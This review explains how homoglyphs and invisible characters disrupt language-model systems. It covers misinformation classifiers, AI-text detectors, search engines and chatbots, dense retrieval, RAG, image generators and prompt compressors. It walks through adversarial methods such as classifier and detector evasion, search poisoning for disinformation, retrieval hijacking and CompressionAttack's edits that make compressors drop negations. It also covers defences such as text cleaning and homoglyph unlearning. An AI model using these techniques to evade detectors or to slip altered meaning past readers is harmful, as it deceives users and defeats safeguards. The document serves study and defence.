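In 2024, the CheckThat! competition asked teams to alter texts so that misinformation classifiers changed their output while the meaning stayed the same. *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024* (Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams, 2024) describes an entry based on homoglyphs. The program masked each word in turn to measure its influence on the classifier's output, then replaced letters in the most influential words with look-alikes. It achieved the following results against a BERT classifier.

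| Type of text | Average length | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 misinformation | 27 words | 91% |
| Biased news | 605 words | 90% |
| Claims for fact-checking | 38 words | 73% |
| Propaganda | 21 words | 47% |
| Rumours | 253 words | 37% |

Roadhouse and colleagues suggest that long texts are harder to alter successfully because they need more changes. The table provides little support for this, since the longest texts had one of the highest success rates and the shortest had one of the lowest. The type of classifier also mattered. In one fact-checking example, the program needed two changes to reverse the verdict of BERT or RoBERTa, but 14 for a BiLSTM, an older design that processes text in sequence.

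The team came fifth of six in the overall ranking but second when human judges rated how well the entries preserved meaning. The overall score included BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, which gave the homoglyph texts only 0.56 to 0.77 across the five tasks. BLEURT is a language model, and it probably received the altered words as unfamiliar fragments and scored them as changes in meaning. If so, the homoglyphs disrupted BLEURT as well as the classifiers, and the overall ranking understated how well the sentences kept their meaning for people.

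Look-alike characters also mislead classifiers that detect machine-written text. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (Dilworth, 2026) summarises RAID, a 2024 benchmark that replaced every letter that had an indistinguishable look-alike. Detection fell by an average of 40.6 per cent across all the detectors except GPTZero, where it fell by 0.3 per cent. The paper also cites a multilingual study in which homoglyphs often defeated detectors, but cleaning the text first easily reversed the effect. A detector's score on altered text may therefore depend more on its cleaning step than on its model.

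Dilworth's own experiment tested whether look-alike characters could help protect people from unwanted identification through their writing. Programs that identify writers often count common words such as "the". If one letter of "the" is Cyrillic, the program may count it as a different word and miss part of the writer's pattern of word use. Dilworth tested this with imposters(), a function in the stylo package for the programming language R, which checks whether a text is closer to a given author's writing than to other people's.

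The test used a single eight-word sentence and put homoglyphs in one more word at each step. Changing one or two words was not enough to hide the author. The score crossed the threshold at three words, or 37.5 per cent, and changing more than half of the words made little further difference. Whether the swapped letters were vowels or consonants also made little difference.

Dilworth extends the result to longer texts and estimates that about 38 words in 101 would need a homoglyph. One eight-word sentence can't support such a rule, because each additional word with a homoglyph raises the percentage by 12.5 points, and the apparent threshold is just the third word. Even in ordinary spelling, eight words give very little evidence of anyone's style. The experiment shows that homoglyphs can disturb this kind of program, but not how many a normal document would need.

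### Pages and queries that do not match

A search engine keeps an index, which lists the pages that contain each word. If a page spells "valve" with a Cyrillic а, a simple index lists that page under a separate entry. Someone who types "valve" on an English keyboard won't find the page, while searching for the altered word by copying it from the page may find only pages with the same alteration.

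Boucher, Pajola and colleagues studied both effects in *Boosting Big Brother* (2023). They feared that a disinformation campaign could publish several pages with the same altered name for a product such as an unproven drug. A reader who copied the name from a social media post into a search engine would find only the campaign's pages and might take them for a consensus. People who typed the name themselves would be unaffected, but the deception could work even if only some readers copied it.

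To measure the effects, the researchers copied articles from Simple English Wikipedia and published each in eight versions, one ordinary and seven altered. Google and Bing indexed the site slowly, and Google had not included all of it after a year, so the team used only 100 articles for those two engines. For Elasticsearch, open-source software that organisations run on their own computers, they indexed the full wiki of 224,219 articles.

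They ran two tests. In the first, they searched for an article's ordinary title among its altered copies to see whether the alteration hid the page. In the second, they searched the whole site for the altered title to see whether the matching copy appeared on the first page of results. The table shows the results for homoglyphs alone, with ordinary spelling for comparison.

| Search engine | Altered pages that an ordinary query missed | Altered pages that a matching altered query found | Ordinary pages that an ordinary query found |
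|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 100% | 97% | 39% |
| Bing | 100% | 71% | 98% |
| Elasticsearch | 100% | 99% | 98% |

Boucher and colleagues suspect that Google's figure for ordinary pages was only 39 per cent because the search engine recognised the ordinary article and the copies with zero-width joiners or non-joiners as duplicates and displayed only one of them. The homoglyph copy escaped this duplicate removal, so it almost always appeared when someone searched for its exact spelling.

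Zero-width spaces hid every page from Google, but zero-width joiners hid only 2 per cent and non-joiners 1 per cent. Bing and Elasticsearch missed every page with any of these three characters. The Bing figures are less reliable because Bing indexed fewer pages.

The homoglyph version of the wiki test replaced every character with a randomly chosen look-alike, and some of the replacements were noticeable. For Elasticsearch, the team repeated the test with look-alikes they had picked by hand to match the originals as closely as possible. Ordinary queries again missed every altered page, and altered queries again found 99 per cent of them. A closer visual match makes no difference to an index that compares code points. These figures don't apply to retrieval systems that compare embeddings.

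### A few changed letters in an ordinary search

A further experiment used between one and nine changes in each of 100 questions and searched the open web. The researchers measured the share of the original results that disappeared:

disruption = 1 − (number of results shared by both queries) / (number of results for the ordinary query)

If an ordinary query returns ten pages and the altered query returns three of them, the disruption is 0.7. According to Boucher, nine homoglyphs produced a disruption of 0.77 on Google and 0.88 on Bing, while nine zero-width joiners produced 0.02 on Google and 0.86 on Bing. Disruption generally increased with the number of changes, probably because a single random change often falls in a word that matters little to the search.

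The team also replaced letters in the wiki's article titles with homoglyphs and gave the titles to two chatbots that searched the web, Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard. They compared each reply with the reply to the ordinary title. When every letter was replaced, Bing's citations changed by 93 per cent and Bard's by 100 per cent. Similarity between the texts of the replies fell by 85 per cent for Bing and 88 per cent for Bard.

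These chatbot results are harder to interpret than the search results, because a chatbot may word the same answer differently each time and a title alone provides little context for inferring the intended words. Homoglyphs and reorderings still had far larger effects than the other changes, which ordinary variation would not explain.

These figures describe the services as they were in 2023 or earlier. Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini, which uses newer models. Google also probably improved its handling of zero-width joiners during the research. Boucher writes that before the team reported the problem, Google returned about 990 million results for "The meaning of life" but none when the phrase contained 250 joiners. In the later wiki tests, Google handled joiners almost perfectly, but homoglyphs still caused nearly complete failures.

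### An early test on summarisers

*Boosting Big Brother* also tested summarisation. Boucher and colleagues knew of no earlier research on deliberately misleading summarisers, which makes theirs the earliest known direct test of look-alikes on a system that compresses text. They tested three models from the BART family on 500 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They used homoglyphs, invisible characters and deletions, but left out reordering because they could not reliably restore the order of the words in the summaries.

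Their procedure first altered the whole article, then removed unnecessary changes while checking that the summary remained very different from the original summary. They ran this search on only one of the three models, then tested whether the same altered articles also affected the other two.

The researchers removed the hidden changes from the output before comparing summaries, because otherwise words that looked identical would have counted as different. They then compared the summaries using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. They aimed for a score of 0.1 or less.

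The researchers concluded that hidden changes can disrupt summarisers as well as search engines. The substitutions therefore survived summarisation, but a low BLEU score doesn't mean a summary is false. Two accurate summaries of a news article may share few phrases if they cover different points. The test also altered articles heavily, so it can't show what substituting a single letter would do.

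Boucher and colleagues distinguish between disrupting a summary in general and keeping a chosen idea out of it, but they tested only general disruption. They did not measure the loss of a particular word, such as "not" from a summary of the valve warning.

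## Embeddings in retrieval and image generation

A keyword index misses a page whose spelling differs from the query's by a single code point. Dense retrieval, which many newer search systems use, compares embedding vectors instead of words. It computes a vector for every document in advance and one for each query as it arrives, then returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's.

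An embedding model is a lossy compressor with a fixed output size. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, released in 2025, turns any text of up to about 32,000 tokens into 4,096 numbers, whether the text is the valve warning or a 20,000-word manual. At two bytes each, the numbers take up about 8 kilobytes. The manual takes up about 120 kilobytes, so the numbers cannot hold every word of it.

In a search system, this loss affects only which documents a user finds. The system normally stores the original text next to the vector and returns that text, so "nоt" comes back intact, with its Cyrillic о. But the search may miss the warning or rank it below a page describing the valve as safe.

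### Pooling and cosine similarity

The model produces one vector per token, then reduces them to a single vector in a step called pooling. Some models average the token vectors. Others keep only the vector of a special marker at the start of the text, or that of the last token, because attention has already brought information from the rest of the text to that position.

Most systems then compare two vectors, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

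cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The following example averages invented token vectors of two numbers each. The ordinary "not" has the vector (1, 3), the spelling with a Cyrillic о has (3, −2), and every other token has (2, 1). For simplicity, the altered word stays one token.

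| | Text of 5 tokens | Text of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average with "not" | (1.80, 1.40) | (1.99, 1.02) |
| Average with "nоt" | (2.20, 0.40) | (2.01, 0.97) |
| Shift | (0.40, −1.00) | (0.02, −0.05) |
| Cosine similarity of the two averages | 0.89 | 0.9997 |

The swap changes one token vector by (2, −5), and averaging divides that change by the number of tokens. The swap therefore moves the embedding of a short query or a one-line warning much further than that of a long page.

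The odd spelling barely changes the long text's vector because the word "not" itself has little effect on it. This stability is a drawback, since even deleting "not" would leave the cosine similarity to the original above 0.9999.

In real models, the altered word usually becomes several tokens, and attention lets those tokens change the vectors of their neighbours. Models that keep only the first or last token's vector don't divide by length, so a long text may protect them less.

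Interpreting a cosine similarity also requires reference values. *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024) provides some for the embedding model mxbai-embed-large. Pairs of different documents had a median similarity of 0.47, and 99 per cent of them scored below about 0.71. Documents compared with copies of themselves that contained extra, manipulative text had a median of 0.93. By these values, a similarity of 0.89 would still indicate that two texts are closely related.

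Even a small shift can change a ranking if many documents have nearly the same score. Lopez Fune (2026) argues in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* that similarity scores can become nearly equal when vectors have many dimensions, which makes a query's nearest neighbours unstable.

### What contrastive training rewards

Embedding models learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a page that answers it. Training pulls the two vectors together and pushes the vectors of unrelated texts away. A common form of the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is

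loss = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(s(q, dᵢ)/τ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity, q is a text, d⁺ is its partner, the sum covers the partner and the unrelated texts, and τ is a small constant. The loss is low when q is much closer to its partner than to anything else.

This formula has no term for spelling. A model would learn to ignore a Cyrillic о in an English word if the training pairs often contained the same sentence in both spellings, but such pairs are rare. Cyrillic letters do appear in Russian training text, where they carry information. The Russian word "сор" (litter) looks just like the English "cop", and a multilingual search system has to distinguish them.

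Tao and colleagues found that this kind of training does little for altered letters. They trained eight language models with different designs on the same 50,000 sentence pairs. When words were missing, the models' scores differed from one another by an average of 14.3 per cent before training and only 2.8 per cent afterwards. When characters were changed at random, the average difference fell from 29.7 to 13.0 per cent, so the models still reacted quite differently. After training, the model that reads single characters kept 70 per cent of its score when a tenth of the characters were wrong, against 49 to 55 per cent for three models with ordinary tokenisers.

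Training on corrupted text helps somewhat. When Tao and colleagues replaced half of the training pairs with pairs made of a clean sentence and its corrupted copy, the model kept 59 per cent of its score on corrupted text, up from 52 per cent, but did slightly worse on clean text.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of detectors for machine-written text, reports that repairing look-alikes in the training text removed the examples from which the detector could learn to handle them. Repairing them when the detector was in use worked well, so the detector trains on raw text and cleans only the text it later receives. An embedding model might benefit from the same arrangement, although a search system would also have to clean the documents in its index.

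### Measured effects on search

The recent measurements of dense retrieval described here use typos and random characters, and none tests homoglyphs separately. The results show how sensitive the vectors are to spelling in general.

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) misspelt one keyword in each query by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters. In MS MARCO, a collection of real web queries averaging six words, this alters roughly 3 per cent of a query's characters. The study measured retrieval quality with nDCG@10, a score that is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results. The table shows how much of that score the models lost.

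| Model | Numbers in the vector | Pooling | Score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (2022) | 768 | Average | About 42% |
| BGE-M3 (2024) | 1,024 | Marker at the start | About 17% |
| Qwen3, Linq and GTE (2024–2025) | 3,584 to 4,096 | Last token | 6% to 12% |
| DIVER and ReasonEmbed (2025) | 2,560 and 4,096 | Last token | About 27% |

The models in the last two rows build on large language models, but DIVER and ReasonEmbed specialise in questions that need reasoning. ReasonEmbed lost at least twice as much as Qwen3 despite having the same pooling method and vector length, so neither feature explains the difference. The study suggests, but does not show, that pretraining on messy web text may help the better models.

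Misspellings reduced the performance of Qwen3, Linq and GTE less than ordinary synonyms did. Synonyms reduced the tested models' performance by 22 to 27 per cent on the same queries. But the test altered only keywords of more than three letters, so it would not have changed "not".

Tao and colleagues tested heavier damage, replacing a tenth of the characters in search queries about scientific claims and leaving the documents clean. Nine embedding models kept 56 to 77 per cent of their nDCG@10 score, compared with 92 to 97 per cent when a tenth of the words were missing. On sentence similarity, the measured share kept was 51 to 63 per cent, somewhat above the fitted curves reported earlier.

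Commercial embedding models also have trouble separating spelling from meaning. *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) compared documents with three kinds of altered version. The vector for a version with superficial changes, such as typos or synonyms, should be closest to the original, followed by a summary and then a version with a changed meaning, such as a negation. Google's gemini-embedding-001 produced this order for 31.9 per cent of documents, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large for 24.3 per cent and the smaller text-embedding-3-small for 1.1 per cent.

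For the valve warning, the correct order would place "The valve is nоt safe" closer to the original than "The valve is safe". The low scores suggest that people building a search system can't assume this order. Typos may not have caused most of the failures, because a document also counted as a failure if only its summary was in the wrong place.

### How homoglyphs might differ from typos

Replacing a letter with a homoglyph could do less harm than replacing it with a random letter. A homoglyph always stands for the same ordinary letter, so a model that has seen enough examples can learn the substitution. A random letter doesn't show which letter it replaced, and it may turn one English word into another.

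A homoglyph could also do more harm than a typo, because it belongs to another script. A misspelling of "valve" usually still contains only English letters, but replacing the "a" with a Cyrillic "а" could pull the vector towards Russian text. If the tokeniser has no entry for the Cyrillic letter, the vector may leave out the whole word.

*SilverSpeak* (2024), a study of homoglyphs and detectors of machine-written text, examined ArguGPT, a detector based on Facebook's RoBERTa. It removed the part of the model that classifies text and averaged the token vectors that the rest produced for each text. On a two-dimensional map of these averages, the original human-written and machine-written texts formed separate groups. When a tenth of the characters were replaced with homoglyphs, texts from both classes mixed together in a third region.

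The altered texts thus resembled one another more than they resembled their originals, and the vectors lost the distinction the detector needed. A search system using such vectors might return altered pages for altered queries, much as keyword engines did in the Cambridge experiments. But ArguGPT is not a search model, and a flattened map does not reliably show the distances between vectors.

Repairing the text before computing the vector should avoid much of the problem. *The Lies Characters Tell* used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to repair tweets containing homoglyphs. The repaired tweets had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.96 when the model chose which characters to replace, and 0.91 when a program first replaced the non-Latin characters with a placeholder and the model filled the gaps. These scores cover only the repaired tweets, so they don't measure how far the homoglyphs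 had moved the vectors.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers a question using documents that a search system has found. If the search returns irrelevant or hostile documents, the model may write a fluent answer based on them.

A single rare symbol can change which texts a search returns. *EmoRAG* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied emoticons, which are faces made of ordinary punctuation. When a query contained one, the search almost always returned unrelated texts containing the same emoticon, even though there were only five such texts among millions. The same queries returned none of them without the emoticon, and a different emoticon didn't trigger the effect either.

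Zhou and colleagues suggest that emoticons are too rare in training data for the models to represent them reliably. That explanation would also apply to a Cyrillic letter inside an English word, so a query containing a look-alike might retrieve texts that contain the same one. The study didn't test look-alikes, and an emoticon is a visible string of several characters rather than one disguised letter.

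They also report that larger models are more vulnerable, which seems to conflict with the typo results, where some large models did best. The evidence for an effect of size is weak because almost every model scored near the maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smaller models scored 0.96 to 0.99 for retrieving the unwanted texts, and the larger ones scored 1.00. The two studies also measured different things. A model can recover the meaning of a misspelt keyword and still give too much weight to an unfamiliar symbol.

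Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli (2025) found in *RAG-Pull* that invisible characters could also change which pieces of code a system retrieved, provided that the tokeniser kept the characters.

### One foreign letter in an image prompt

Unlike a search system, which returns stored text, an image generator creates a picture from the embedding vectors themselves. Changes to the vectors caused by substituting a look-alike character can therefore appear in the picture.

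In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) tested two image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the open-source Stable Diffusion. Both used CLIP, a pair of models trained together to match images with their captions. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that guide image generation.

The researchers kept the prompts short and altered unimportant words. For "A photo of an actress", DALL-E 2 generated pictures of women from varied cultural backgrounds. When they replaced the o in "of" with a look-alike letter from the Korean, Arabic or Indian Oriya script, nearly all the pictures showed stereotypical faces, clothing and jewellery from the matching culture.

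The prompt "A city in bright sunshine" normally produced cities in various styles. When a Greek capital Alpha replaced the A, the cities had traditional Greek architecture, and two of the four looked like Athens. "A photo of a flag" normally tended to produce the flag of the United States, but the same substitution produced Greek flags.

Replacing the B in "Ben" with a Cyrillic В in the prompt "Big Ben in the rain" made DALL-E 2 draw rainy places without Big Ben. Changing a letter in this important word removed the subject, whereas a foreign letter in "of" gave the prompt an extra meaning. Both substitutions affected the picture, although no letter appears in it.

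### Measuring the cultural shift

To measure the effect, Struppek and colleagues wrote ten prompts about people, ten about buildings and ten about subjects such as food, clothing and religion. Each prompt contained a placeholder, as in "A small # town". They generated images with the placeholder removed and with a foreign character in its place. For Stable Diffusion, they made ten images per prompt in each condition, using the same random starting values for both.

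A separate image-matching model, OpenCLIP, then compared every image with a prompt that named the culture, such as "A small Greek town". The researchers called the average relative increase in similarity the Relative Bias:

Relative Bias = (1/N) Σᵢ [ S(x̃ᵢ, zᵢ) − S(xᵢ, zᵢ) ] / S(xᵢ, zᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image from the plain prompt, x̃ᵢ is the matching image from the prompt with the foreign character, zᵢ is the prompt that names the culture, S is the cosine similarity and N is the number of image pairs. As a hypothetical example, if the similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.25, the Relative Bias would be 25 per cent.

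In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the Greek letter mainly affected buildings. The Korean letter and a letter used in several African languages had their strongest effects on people, and the Arabic letter affected all three groups of prompts. The Cyrillic letter had the weakest effect, though it was still noticeable.

This test inserted a free-standing character where an adjective would go, rather than replacing a letter inside a word. A tokeniser keeps a free-standing character separate, which makes its script easier for the encoder to identify. The measurements therefore support the actress and city examples, but they don't show how large the shift is when a look-alike replaces one letter in the word "of".

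Longer and more detailed prompts could weaken the effect or hide it completely, and explicit details such as hair colour could override it. Using several foreign letters sometimes made it stronger. DALL-E 2 gave similar but more variable results, partly because users couldn't fix its random starting values.

### Why the encoder reads a letter as a culture

CLIP learned from 400 million images and captions collected from the internet. Captions with Greek letters are more likely than other captions to describe something Greek, so the letters help the model match captions to images. CLIP's byte-level tokeniser preserves a Greek omicron, so the letter is a clue about the subject even in an English prompt.

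Struppek and colleagues checked this with the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures whether two groups of items have different associations. For Greek, they compared Latin and Greek letters with words such as "USA" and "Berlin" on one side and "Greece" and "Athens" on the other. The association of a word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

where a runs over the Latin letters in set A and b over the Greek letters in set B. The effect size is the difference between the average associations of the two groups of words, divided by the standard deviation across all the words. A large positive value means that Greek letters go with Greek words and Latin letters with Western ones.

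| Letters | Effect size, CLIP | Effect size, multilingual CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.11 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | −0.46 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | −0.24 |
| Korean | 1.61 | −0.23 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.40 |

All five effects were statistically significant in ordinary CLIP, but none were in the multilingual version. The multilingual encoder was trained on about a hundred languages, so its training data would have included Greek letters in sentences about all kinds of subjects, and a letter alone would be little help in predicting what a picture shows. The test used small groups of words and letters, so it can't rule out a weak effect in the multilingual model.

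In a further experiment, the researchers tested the encoder's effect separately from the prompt's spelling. They subtracted CLIP's vector for the Latin o from its vector for a foreign look-alike and added the difference to the vectors for the ordinary prompt "A man sitting at a table". The pictures took on features of the culture associated with the look-alike, even though the prompt contained only Latin letters. This is good evidence that the shift in the vectors is enough to produce the effect.

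### Homoglyph unlearning

The researchers' remedy, "homoglyph unlearning", retrains only the text encoder. It starts with two copies of the encoder. One copy, E, stays fixed, and training adjusts the other, E′, to reduce this loss:

loss = −mean cos(E(z), E′(z)) − Σₕ mean cos(E(z′), E′(z′ₕ))

The first term rewards the new encoder for producing the same vectors as the old one on ordinary prompts z. For each homoglyph h, the second term replaces one letter of another ordinary prompt z′ with h to make z′ₕ, and rewards the new encoder for giving z′ₕ the vector that the old encoder gave z′.

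Struppek and colleagues trained for 500 steps on five look-alikes of the letter o, using 128 ordinary prompts and another 128 for each look-alike at every step. This removed nearly all of the Relative Bias in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Image quality hardly changed. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower, rose from 17.05 to 17.22. The image-drawing part needed no retraining because the new vectors stayed close to the old ones.

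The first term is probably essential. When Tao and colleagues retrained a finished language model on corrupted text without special precautions, its resistance to noise seemed to improve, but its accuracy on ordinary tasks fell almost to zero.

For unlearning, the researchers left out ordinary prompts that already contained one of the five homoglyphs, so nothing in the loss protected the meaning of those letters in real Greek, Korean or Arabic words. Someone who writes a Greek place name in Greek might get a worse picture afterwards, and the quality score would not reveal this because the test used English captions. The method also covers only the look-alikes in its training list.

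Blocking foreign letters would be simpler, but it would stop people from using names and words that have no Latin spelling. Struppek and colleagues also question whether the behaviour is always undesirable. The generators favoured Western and especially American subjects by default, and a user could add a letter from their own script to get pictures closer to their own culture. That argument doesn't apply to users whose letters were swapped without their knowledge.

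### Newer image generators

The original experiments don't show whether current image generators still behave this way. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the newest version in the study, most of the shifts were smaller than in version 1.5, and the Cyrillic and African ones had almost disappeared, but the Korean one seemed stronger. That version's text encoder also came from OpenCLIP, the family of models used to evaluate the images, so the comparison was less independent than the one for version 1.5.

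Many later generators encode prompts with a language model, sometimes alongside CLIP. Google's Imagen, an early example, used T5. Struppek and colleagues had no access to Imagen but expected similar behaviour, because its training data also included captions from the internet.

The tokeniser could change the outcome. If T5's tokeniser replaced the letter with an unknown token, the encoder might still recognise the word but could hardly associate the letter with Greece or Korea. A multilingual language model would receive the letter intact. The result for multilingual CLIP suggests that such a model might treat the letter as weaker evidence of a culture, but a generator that also used the original CLIP encoder could still associate the letter with that culture.

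## Prompt compressors that delete tokens

To save tokens, many developers run long text, such as the pages a search system has retrieved, through a prompt compressor before a language model reads it. The compressors described here use a small model to delete tokens, then pass the rest, in order, to the larger model that answers the question. (Compressors that rewrite the text work more like summarisers.)

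### Selective Context

Li, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models*, introduced Selective Context, which deletes the text with the lowest surprisal. They argue that a language model could have guessed such text from what surrounds it, or already knows it from training. The method works as follows:

1. A small language model reads the text and gives each token a surprisal.
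2. The program groups the tokens into units, which can be single tokens, phrases or sentences, and adds up the surprisals in each unit.
3. It keeps every unit whose total reaches a chosen percentile. At the 50th percentile, about half of the units disappear.

Deleting whole phrases gave the best results. The program groups words only into noun phrases, such as "The valve", because verb phrases can become very long. In one published example, the 50th-percentile setting kept 57.2 per cent of the tokens. A passage about "models that have to learn how to perform multiple tasks" became "models have to how", which omits the verb "learn" and the tasks.

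Removing half of the context cut memory use by 36 per cent and running time by 32 per cent. The answers stayed close to those from the full text, with a drop of only 0.023 in BERTScore, an embedding-based measure of similarity. BERTScore can stay high when a single "not" is deleted, so it is a poor test of whether the valve warning keeps its meaning.

### The valve sentence under a surprisal filter

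The probabilities below are invented for a case in which the small model splits "nоt" into three tokens and gives the next word a slightly lower probability after the odd spelling.

| Token | Probability in the ordinary sentence | Surprisal | Probability in the look-alike sentence | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| valve | 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
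| is | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| not | 1/16 | 4 bits | | |
| n | | | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| о (Cyrillic) | | | 1/4,096 | 12 bits |
| t | | | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| safe | 1/32 | 5 bits | 1/64 | 6 bits |

The n is unexpected because few English words start with a separate n token, and the Cyrillic letter is even more unexpected. The t is easy to predict if the model has identified the word that the pieces spell. Applying the percentile rule to these numbers gives the following outputs.

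| Units and cut-off | Ordinary sentence | Look-alike sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, 50th percentile | valve not safe | valve nо safe |
| Tokens, 60th percentile | valve safe | valve nо |
| Phrases, 50th percentile | The valve safe | The valve nоt |

In the second and third rows, compression deletes "not" from the ordinary spelling, which turns the warning into an assurance. With the odd spelling, it keeps all or most of "not" but deletes "safe". The result is incomplete, but a reader would at least suspect a problem with the valve.

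The phrase filter keeps "nоt" whole because it adds the surprisals of the pieces, 10 + 12 + 1 = 23 bits, compared with 4 bits for the ordinary word. A token filter scores each piece separately and may delete the predictable t. It could also split a rarer look-alike, such as the bold 𝐨. If the character's four bytes are separate tokens and the filter deletes one, the remaining bytes no longer form a valid character.

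In a long document, the extra pieces leave less room for the other words. The 1,000-word page from the section on tokenisers grows from 1,300 tokens to 1,500 when every tenth word has a look-alike. If the compressor can keep only 650 tokens and keeps every piece of the 100 altered words, those words take up 330. That leaves 320 for the other 900 words, or about 27 per cent of their tokens, compared with about half in ordinary spelling. If the limit is instead half of the altered page's tokens, the other words keep about 36 per cent.

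### LLMLingua and its budget

In *LLMLingua*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) built on Selective Context but objected that Selective Context ignores how deleting one word affects the value of the remaining words. They also noted that the small model's probabilities may differ from those of the answering model, and trained the small model further on text generated by a large one to reduce the difference.

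LLMLingua ranks tokens by perplexity. For a single token, perplexity is 1/p, so it gives the same order as surprisal. Before deleting anything, the program divides a token budget among the parts of the prompt, which are the instruction, the worked examples and the question. Jiang and colleagues set it to keep 85 per cent of the instruction and 90 per cent of the question, so the examples absorb most of the cuts:

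rate for examples = (τL − 0.85 × Lᵢ − 0.9 × L_q) / Lₑ

Here τ is the share of the prompt to keep, L is its length in tokens, and Lᵢ, L_q and Lₑ are the lengths of the instruction, question and examples. Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens has an instruction of 100, a question of 50 and examples totalling 850. To keep half of the prompt, the program reserves 85 tokens for the instruction and 45 for the question. That leaves 370 tokens for the examples, about 44 per cent of their original length.

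The program then removes whole examples. It ranks them by perplexity and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they fill about twice the examples' share of the budget. Any unused budget goes back to the instruction and question. An example full of look-alikes would probably rank near the top, so it could displace an example in ordinary spelling.

Next, LLMLingua splits the text into segments of 100 tokens. The small model calculates each token's probability from the earlier tokens in the segment and the shortened text before the segment. LLMLingua then sets a threshold for each segment, based on the segment's perplexities and target rate, and keeps only the tokens whose perplexity is above it.

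LLMLingua's small model reads the shortened text, so after one "nоt" has been kept, the next may be easier to predict and have lower surprisal. A document that spelled every "not" with a Cyrillic о might therefore keep the early ones and lose later ones. Selective Context should be less prone to this because it calculates surprisal one sentence at a time. Li and colleagues chose this method after noticing that models tend to give later text lower surprisal. Neither paper tested the effect on repeated look-alikes.

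Jiang and colleagues report that LLMLingua can compress prompts by up to 20 times with little loss of performance. On conversations cut to about a third of their length, it scored 19.55 on BLEU (on a scale from 0 to 100), compared with 15.79 for Selective Context.

### LLMLingua-2

*LLMLingua-2* (2024) replaces surprisal with a trained classifier. Kummer et al. (2026), in *Prompt Compression in the Wild*, describe it as an encoder model with an added layer that sorts tokens into those to keep and those to drop. The training examples were meeting transcripts that GPT-4 had shortened. If y is 1 for a token GPT-4 kept and 0 for one it dropped, and q is the classifier's estimated probability of keeping it, the usual training loss for one token is

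loss = −[ y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q) ]

To shorten a new text, the program scores every token and keeps enough of the highest-scoring ones to reach the target rate. The scores don't depend directly on surprisal, so an unexpected token gets a high score only if the classifier has learned that tokens like it are worth keeping. English meeting transcripts contain hardly any words with a Cyrillic letter in the middle, so the classifier could treat the pieces of "nоt" as an important word, a name or noise.

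For example, suppose the classifier gives "valve" a score of 0.95, "safe" 0.90, n 0.40, t 0.30, "is" 0.20, and both "The" and the Cyrillic о 0.10. If it keeps four of the seven tokens, the output is "valve nt safe". These scores are also invented, but they show how a classifier could cut the letter that a surprisal filter would be most likely to keep. If the program averaged the scores of a word's pieces, it would keep or drop "nоt" as a whole.

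*Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the classifier's encoder reads the text in both directions. This is an advantage over the older methods because the classifier can use the word "safe" when scoring the pieces before it. The small models in Selective Context and LLMLingua have to score the n before they reach the t.

The effect also depends on the kind of look-alike. LLMLingua-2's encoder is XLM-R, whose tokeniser turns full-width and bold letters into ordinary ones but leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged. The classifier should therefore score "nｏt" and "n𝐨t" the same as "not". If the program rebuilds its output from the tokens, the ordinary letter also appears in the shortened text. A smaller version uses multilingual BERT, whose tokeniser may replace each of these spellings with an unknown token.

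### CompressionAttack

*CompressionAttack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies whether someone could publish text with small edits that change what a compressor keeps. It lists negation words such as "not" among the details a reader could lose this way. The experiments covered Selective Context and LLMLingua but not LLMLingua-2.

They used Wikipedia passages, each paired with a question, and edited only the passage. They first ranked the words by perplexity using a reference model, then searched through altered spellings of selected words until the perplexity crossed a target value. These "token-level" edits used visually similar letters, ordinary typos and separators inserted into words. Separate "word-level" edits used synonyms, extra punctuation and connecting words such as "however".

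An edit succeeded if the answering model's answer differed from its original one. The table gives the success rates with Llama-3.1-8B as the answering model.

| Change to the passage | Selective Context | LLMLingua |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random character changes in the selected words | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Token-level edits | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Word-level edits | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Compression alone changed about one answer in seven (first row). Random character changes added only 2 or 3 percentage points, so an accidental look-alike probably does much less harm than might be expected from the token-level figures. This fits the prediction that compressors tend to keep oddly spelled words, although the table doesn't show which words remained.

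### Edits that lower surprisal

To get a word deleted, Liu and colleagues searched for a spelling with lower perplexity than a word near the cut-off. To keep a word, they searched for a spelling with higher perplexity. A homoglyph should nearly always raise surprisal, so it is suited to keeping words rather than getting them deleted.

A look-alike character could still lead to deletions indirectly. The first odd piece of a word may make later pieces predictable, such as the t in "nоt", and the filter may cut them. The extra pieces may also use up the budget, causing the filter to delete neighbouring words.

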